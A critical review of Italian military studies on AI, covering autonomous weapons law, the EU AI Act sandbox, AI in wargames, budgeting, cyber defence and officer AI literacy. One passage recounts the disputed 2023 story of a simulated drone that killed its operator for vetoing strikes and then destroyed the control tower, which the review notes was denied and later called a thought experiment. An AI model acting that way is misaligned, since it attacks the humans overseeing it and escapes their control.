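Marsili argues that autonomous weapons break the chain of command, which normally lets investigators trace a decision to a person. Software makes the decision instead, and with machine learning even experts may be unable to reconstruct why (the "black box" problem). He proposes human supervision with an override but does not say who should answer for an unlawful killing, whereas the officers in the 2023 study named the commander. A court can still hold the commander responsible, because it can identify who deployed the weapon without knowing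 why the software made its decision. However, the black box problem makes it harder to prove that the commander should have expected the failure.

The article surveys other people's arguments, with no new data or detailed case, and uses sources unevenly. Marsili cites the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law of cyber operations, for statements about autonomous weapons. He describes the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export control scheme, as binding and presents an American export regulation as international. These mistakes matter because the article's main proposal is more binding international law.

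### The AI Act as a middle way

Marsili sees two competing policies. The first is to regulate, though he warns that bans can fail. Pope Innocent II condemned the crossbow in 1139, but armies kept using it because it worked. The second is to stay ahead of rivals, as the United States has tried to do with China in quantum computing. Marsili finds a middle way in the "regulatory sandbox" of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that bans some uses of AI and sets stricter rules for riskier systems. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a new system for a limited time under a public authority's supervision before putting it on the market.

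Marsili places the sandbox in Article 53, which was its number in the European Commission's 2021 draft. In the Act as adopted, the sandbox is in Article 57, and Article 53 sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. He also describes the European AI Office as proposed under Article 56, but the Commission had already set it up in early 2024, and the Act deals with it in Article 64.

The numbering is a minor error, but the Act's scope is a serious problem for the proposal. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems that companies sell or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Marsili mentions this exclusion but doesn't consider how it affects his middle way. The Act still covers dual-use products, such as navigation software that a company sells to both farmers and the army. A sandbox could test that software for the farmers,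 but nobody would be using the sandbox to check how the software behaves in an armed drone.

Supervised testing is still a good idea for weapons. It would need another legal basis, and the Article 36 review looks like the obvious one.

Marsili's three closing recommendations include flexible regulators, modelled on the AI Office, that would keep standards up to date, including those for autonomous weapons. The AI Office currently has no power over purely military systems. He also wants outside experts to audit developers of dual-use AI. He compares these audits to the impact assessments in EU data protection law, but those are weaker because the organisation handling the data carries out its own assessment. The audits are probably his most practical idea, since a government could require them in its purchasing contracts without waiting for a treaty.

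Finally, he proposes turning the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which he says 52 states have signed, into a binding treaty under the United Nations. The United States launched the declaration in 2023 as a non-binding text. Given US resistance to binding rules at the CCW conference in November 2026, many signatories may have joined because the declaration did not bind them.

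### Shorter articles on AI

The same issue of the journal includes R. Messina's *Cognitive Warfare, an urgent fix for the Italian definition*. Cognitive warfare usually means trying to influence how an opponent's soldiers and citizens see events and make decisions. As the title indicates, Messina considers Italy's definition inadequate. The wording matters because a loose definition could include ordinary political persuasion.

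The *Osservatorio* has recently treated AI more as a tool of propaganda and surveillance than as a weapon. In 2024, Bertolotti wrote about Russia's use of digital diplomacy, cyber warfare and AI in the fifth issue, and about AI as both a threat to democracy and a solution for it in the sixth. Flavia Lucenti's article in the sixth issue covered digital surveillance in China. The second and third issues of 2025 have no article on military AI or drones.

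Cinzia De Iesu's article in the fourth issue deals much more directly with weapons. It opens with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved computers that reported five American missiles, because he thought a real attack would involve far more. She concludes that a human must validate every military target. But the operator of a swarm may not have the several minutes that Petrov had, or as good a reason to doubt the machine.

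A second, less reliable story is that a drone in a 2023 American simulation supposedly killed its operator for vetoing a strike, then destroyed the control tower when programmers forbade it to kill the operator. De Iesu notes that the US Air Force denied the story, but attributes the denial to public alarm. The officer who told the story later said it was a thought experiment, and a newspaper headline in De Iesu's bibliography calls the test fake.

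Her account of responsibility is more useful. If a weapon acts with full autonomy, she holds responsible whoever decided to deploy it, usually the political or military leadership. This places responsibility at a higher level than the 2023 study does with its field commander, and it fits cases where a government has bought a weapon that no commander could control.

De Iesu also explains that Italy's defence ministry carries out Article 36 reviews with the defence committees of both houses of parliament, which examine spending on new weapons. One advantage is that the reviews start before the ministry buys anything. But approving a budget does not test whether a target recognition system can tell an ambulance from an army truck, and she does not say who does this testing.

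She relies on the defence staff's 2023 AI strategy, which the Ministero della Difesa has since followed with *AI and Defence 2026*. The new strategy is official policy, unlike the articles, and calls for the ministry to integrate AI throughout Italian defence within a limited time.

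## Studies of AI for wargaming, budgets, training and cyber defence

Integrating AI throughout Italian defence means using it in offices and classrooms as well as in weapons. Staff officers could use it to test plans, forecast spending or protect networks. Errors here rarely kill anyone directly, but they can end up in a plan or budget that does harm later. CASD's authors are much more enthusiastic about AI for wargames than for financial work, though the study of financial work is more careful.

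### What AI could do in a wargame

Twelve officers, including one from Argentina and one from Pakistan, wrote IRAD's *Wargaming e Intelligenza Artificiale* during the same staff course that produced the 2023 weapons study. They finished it in the same month as that study.

A wargame simulates a conflict without moving real forces, so a staff can try a risky plan without losing anyone. The players' decisions change what happens next. A blue team usually represents the players' own side and a red team the enemy. One side acts, the other reacts, and the first responds to that reaction. Analysts then work out which decisions went wrong.

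The officers think software agents could play individual tanks, ships and aircraft in a wargame, or the whole red team. AI could also write scenarios, adjust the difficulty to each player and search the results for patterns.

Engineers can in turn use games to learn how people reason. In the Reliability Game, which Francesca de Rosa and colleagues developed, people play the same scenario several times, and only the sources of their information change. The shifts in their beliefs indicate how much they trust each kind of source. Engineers can use these findings to design software that combines reports of uneven quality.

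### Two examples with little AI in them

The group's main example is the Joint Warfare System (JWARS), a late-1990s American simulation of whole campaigns. A scenario can begin before the fighting, with units still travelling to the theatre, so planners can see how much depends on transport. The simulated commanders act on information from sensors and reports, which may be wrong, or may arrive late when the network is congested.

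JWARS then compares the situation with plans and rules that users entered beforehand. If a plan calls for a unit to counterattack on a certain day, the program checks conditions such as the unit's strength and position. If the unit cannot carry out the attack, the program marks it as "off-plan".

This describes a large simulation well, but it has little to do with modern AI. The officers rely mainly on an overview from 2000 and admit that they found no published information about the AI in JWARS. They guess that it follows rules and draws on stored knowledge. That would be an older kind of AI, in which people write the rules and the program does not learn new ones by playing.

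Their other main example is a 2020 RAND experiment. Players fought two company-sized battles between American and Russian forces, set in the Baltic region in 2030. In one game, soldiers steered the Americans' robotic combat vehicles remotely. In the other, the vehicles moved and fired by themselves within the company commander's orders.

The remote vehicles needed a constant line of sight, which slowed the advance, and each operator could control only two at once. The autonomous vehicles avoided both problems but handled complex orders poorly. Players also exposed the remote vehicles to enemy fire more readily than crewed ones, because no lives were at risk.

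The group says AI made it possible to adapt a commercial tabletop game, *Fistful of TOWs 3*, for the experiment. It also says the experimenters changed the rules and added statistics to imitate the vehicles' behaviour. The game therefore shows what would follow if the vehicles had certain limits, but it is much weaker evidence that real vehicles will have them. The players' recklessness is more informative because it was their own choice. It suggests that an army would lose robots faster than planners would expect from experience with crewed vehicles.

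### How Italy compares

The officers' survey gives most space to the United States and does not rank Italy against other countries. BAE Systems had a US contract worth about $19 million to build a prototype wargaming centre for the Marine Corps. Another contract, worth $17 million, was for software to help air force planners generate and compare plans of attack.

The survey is less reliable elsewhere. It presents "Ratnik" as a Russian wargame system, but Ratnik is a set of infantry equipment, and the title of the article the group cites is about Kalashnikovs. It cites the website of the civilian Chinese Academy of Sciences for a Chinese military wargame, and its references for Britain and France are little more than home pages. The chapter is not a sound basis for judging which country is ahead.

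The chapter on Italy is better, probably because most of the authors serve in the forces they describe:

| Service | Wargames in 2023 | Related technology |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Regular use, under a 2019 circular, to compare possible courses of action and train commanders | Tactical simulation software, but no AI in wargames |
| Navy | Mainly in large national exercises and NATO ones | Simulators for ships' bridges, aircraft and combat systems |
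| Air force | No wargames in the doctrinal sense; intelligence and operations staff discuss likely enemy reactions | Real aircraft, simulators and computer-generated forces on one network; AI algorithms in development |

The group also found that the ministry used wargames in exercises but not to make strategic decisions or choose what to buy. This may be its most useful finding, because Italy could close that gap without AI. The officers say that wargaming could spread to every part of the ministry after a change of attitude, whereas AI needs new systems and data networks first. They quote Giulio Douhet, the Italian theorist of air power, who complained that engineers built whatever aircraft they liked and left the users to find a purpose for them. A wargame before a purchase would let the users define what they need.

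### Proposals and risks

The most ambitious proposal is a classified network that links the simulators of all the services, with an AI playing the enemy. Personnel could rehearse an operation shortly before carrying it out and find faults in the plan. IRAD's officers also suggest letting an AI fly a drone into Italian airspace unpredictably, to test everyone from the radar operators to the pilots who intercept it. The drone test would be easier to evaluate because the air force could measure how long each step took.

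They go much further in proposing that AI forecast crises in the Sahel, epidemics, and shortages of food and water, so that wargames can test Italy's response. They conclude by citing James Grierson, a British general whose wargame before the First World War anticipated Germany's attack through Belgium. If Grierson could do that without technology, they argue, the possibilities with AI are endless. But one famous success is little evidence of how often such games are right. The group also credits Grierson's game with helping to bring about the Entente Cordiale, but Britain and France signed that in 1904, the year before the game.

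The officers also quote the Soviet strategist Alexander Svechin, who held that each war is unique and extraordinarily hard to predict. If Svechin was right, a model trained on past wars may be a poor guide to the next one. AI scenarios could still help surprise a complacent staff, as long as nobody treats them as forecasts.

The study discusses risks mostly in general terms. AI may behave unpredictably, and an enemy may interfere with it, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a mistake. The group recommends monitoring, emergency procedures for malfunctions and cyberattacks, and rules that keep AI from making certain decisions alone. It also warns that the data a programmer chooses can distort a system from the start. The group worries that political leaders will either trust AI like an oracle or reject it without thinking, and it wants senior officers to advise them.

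The officers do not apply these warnings to their proposal for an AI enemy. They list human biases that can spoil a wargame, such as choosing a scenario that favours one team, and make the game's director responsible for preventing them. An AI red team could introduce the same bias where the director cannot see it. If it were trained on Italian exercises, it would behave as Italian officers expect an enemy to behave, and a plan that beat it might fail against a real opponent.

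### Machine learning for the defence budget

Stefania Rutigliano's *Big Data emergenti dalla gestione finanziaria delle Forze Armate*, finished in September 2024, advises against using AI for military budgets for now, although budgets look like an easier case for machine learning. The forces have years of records and can compare each forecast with what they later spent. Rutigliano reviewed the literature and interviewed experts from several fields.

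Rutigliano distinguishes between descriptive, predictive and prescriptive analysis. Applied to a hypothetical budget for aircraft parts, descriptive analysis would show how much the air force spent in past years, predictive analysis would estimate what it will probably spend next year, and prescriptive analysis would recommend what to do, such as moving money from fuel to parts.

She argues that only prescriptive analysis requires AI, because the forces already have Excel for descriptive work and statistical software can handle predictions. This largely explains her conclusion, but the line between AI and statistical software is less clear than she suggests. She counts machine learning as a form of AI, yet her list of predictive tools includes Python and RapidMiner, which analysts often use for machine learning. The forces could therefore decide against "AI" and still use models that have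 many of the problems she describes.

She sees benefits in AI because it can process more data than a team of people, apply the same method every time and take over some tasks when staff are short. Her first worry is opacity, the "black box" problem that Marsili also sees in autonomous weapons. It matters in budgeting because an officer who cuts flying hours on a program's advice has to be able to justify the cut.

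Errors in the records are another concern because they carry over into the results. Rutigliano relies here on the accuracy principle in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. However, the GDPR covers only personal data, so it would apply to a soldier's pay but generally not to the price of a spare part. The ministry would need its own accuracy standard for most financial records.

She also discusses hallucination, where a system gives answers its data do not support and sometimes invents the references. In her summary, she attributes this partly to bad data, although a language model can invent things even when its data are sound. The danger is greatest if officers ask a chatbot about the accounts. A program that only projects fuel costs cannot invent references, though its forecast may still be badly wrong.

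The last major risk is leakage, in which a system reuses sensitive or classified data in another context and discloses them to other users. Even ordinary spending records could be revealing, since a sudden order for spare parts might point to a coming deployment. Running the system on an isolated military network would greatly reduce the risk of outside disclosure, but the system could still show figures to officers who are not cleared to see them.

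Rutigliano therefore calls for explainable AI, which lets users follow the reasons for a result, and responsible AI, which adds clear accountability and control over data. Rutigliano also wants people to supervise how the system learns, check the data at the source and review the output. These demands are reasonable, although an explanation of a complex model may itself be a simplification. For many budget questions, a simple model that an accountant can read might work nearly as well as a complex one.

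After the interviews, Rutigliano concluded that AI was not a good fit for the forces' present needs and the security of their information. She considers two alternatives, a data analysis system built for the Italian forces or tools already in use at supranational level. The existing tools have a track record but may not suit Italian accounts, while a new system could fit them better but would probably take longer. She does not choose between them and recommends further study of their strengths and weaknesses. Her caution seems sensible, because the savings are uncertain and the security risk would begin as soon as the forces entered their data.

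### Cyber defence

CASD's Cybersecurity, Artificial Intelligence and Simulation for Defence Laboratory (CASD Lab) studies the security and reliability of digital technologies used in defence or affecting public safety. Its subjects include cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machinery, as in a ship's engine room, and cyber ranges, which are practice networks where teams can attack and defend without damaging real ones. The lab also works on military uses of AI and on "virtualized sensing", a term that usually refers to software versions of physical sensors. It emphasises methods that researchers can test empirically, whereas most IRAD studies synthesise published work.

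Rutigliano also briefly discusses cyber defence. Older antivirus programs look for fixed marks of known malware, but attackers have learned to leave fewer of them. Developers therefore train AI on how malware behaves so that it can flag suspicious actions. She also mentions the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which automatic systems had to find and repair flaws in real time. She judged that machines could not yet do this as well as human experts. That judgement is out of date, since by late 2026 AI agents can break into real networks and defenders have to plan for attackers who use them.

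### Teaching officers to use AI

Human supervision works only if the supervisors know enough to notice a mistake, and CASD has some evidence that many do not. Colonel Giacinto D'Urso and Commander Gilberto Petrini presented this evidence at a defence ministry conference in Venice in February 2026. The ministry's undersecretary, Isabella Rauti (2026), published their talk in the conference proceedings, *Le discipline STEM nella Difesa*.

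About 300 CASD students and staff rated their knowledge of AI and answered questions that measured it. Most rated themselves "good" or "excellent", but more than half scored in the lowest bands. Only a minority judged their level correctly, and overestimates were more common than underestimates.

D'Urso and Petrini consider the sample representative because it mixed soldiers and civilians with different jobs and levels of education. It may be representative of CASD, but a school for senior officers and managers is hardly typical of the armed forces. The published text gives no exact percentages, and the size of the gap depends on where the researchers set the cutoff between a low score and a good one. Still, overconfidence among people who may go on to approve AI systems is worrying.

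CASD's response is a basic course in AI literacy. It covers what AI is, how to use it, how to judge its output, and the relevant ethics and rules. Students work through short units, each built around a video of five to eight minutes, with quizzes and simulated decisions. CASD plans to make the material available throughout the defence ministry.

After a scientific committee approved the sources, the course's designers used AI tools such as ChatGPT and NotebookLM to help turn them into lessons, podcasts and videos, some with digital presenters. An AI assistant also wrote the final test. People reviewed the material at every stage. D'Urso and Petrini report that using AI saved a lot of time, but they do not say how much or how many errors the reviewers found.

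Many of the tools were free or trial versions. Using them for teaching material based on public sources carries little risk, but officers who learn on such tools may be tempted to use them for work documents, which could cause the leaks that Rutigliano fears.

General Antonello Vespaziani, who heads the army's training command, told the conference that the army's online portal has nearly 80,000 registered users and offers them introductory AI courses. Users can study on their own, so the figure does not show how many have finished a course.

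Admiral Stefano Barbieri, who commands the navy's schools, said that officers should learn to work with AI without handing their decisions to it. He considered a small on-screen warning that AI may be wrong insufficient, because officers have to know when and why it fails. Like Tamburrini, he cited Kahneman on people's readiness to accept an easy answer. He said training should therefore include cases in which the right decision is to reject the AI's advice.

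Barbieri also argued that military schools cannot wait for feedback from the field before revising their courses, because the technology changes too fast. But they can still check whether the new courses work. CASD's final test lets students retry until they pass, so a pass may show little more than persistence. A better check would be to give students the original survey questions and see whether their opinion of their own skill matches their scores more closely than before.
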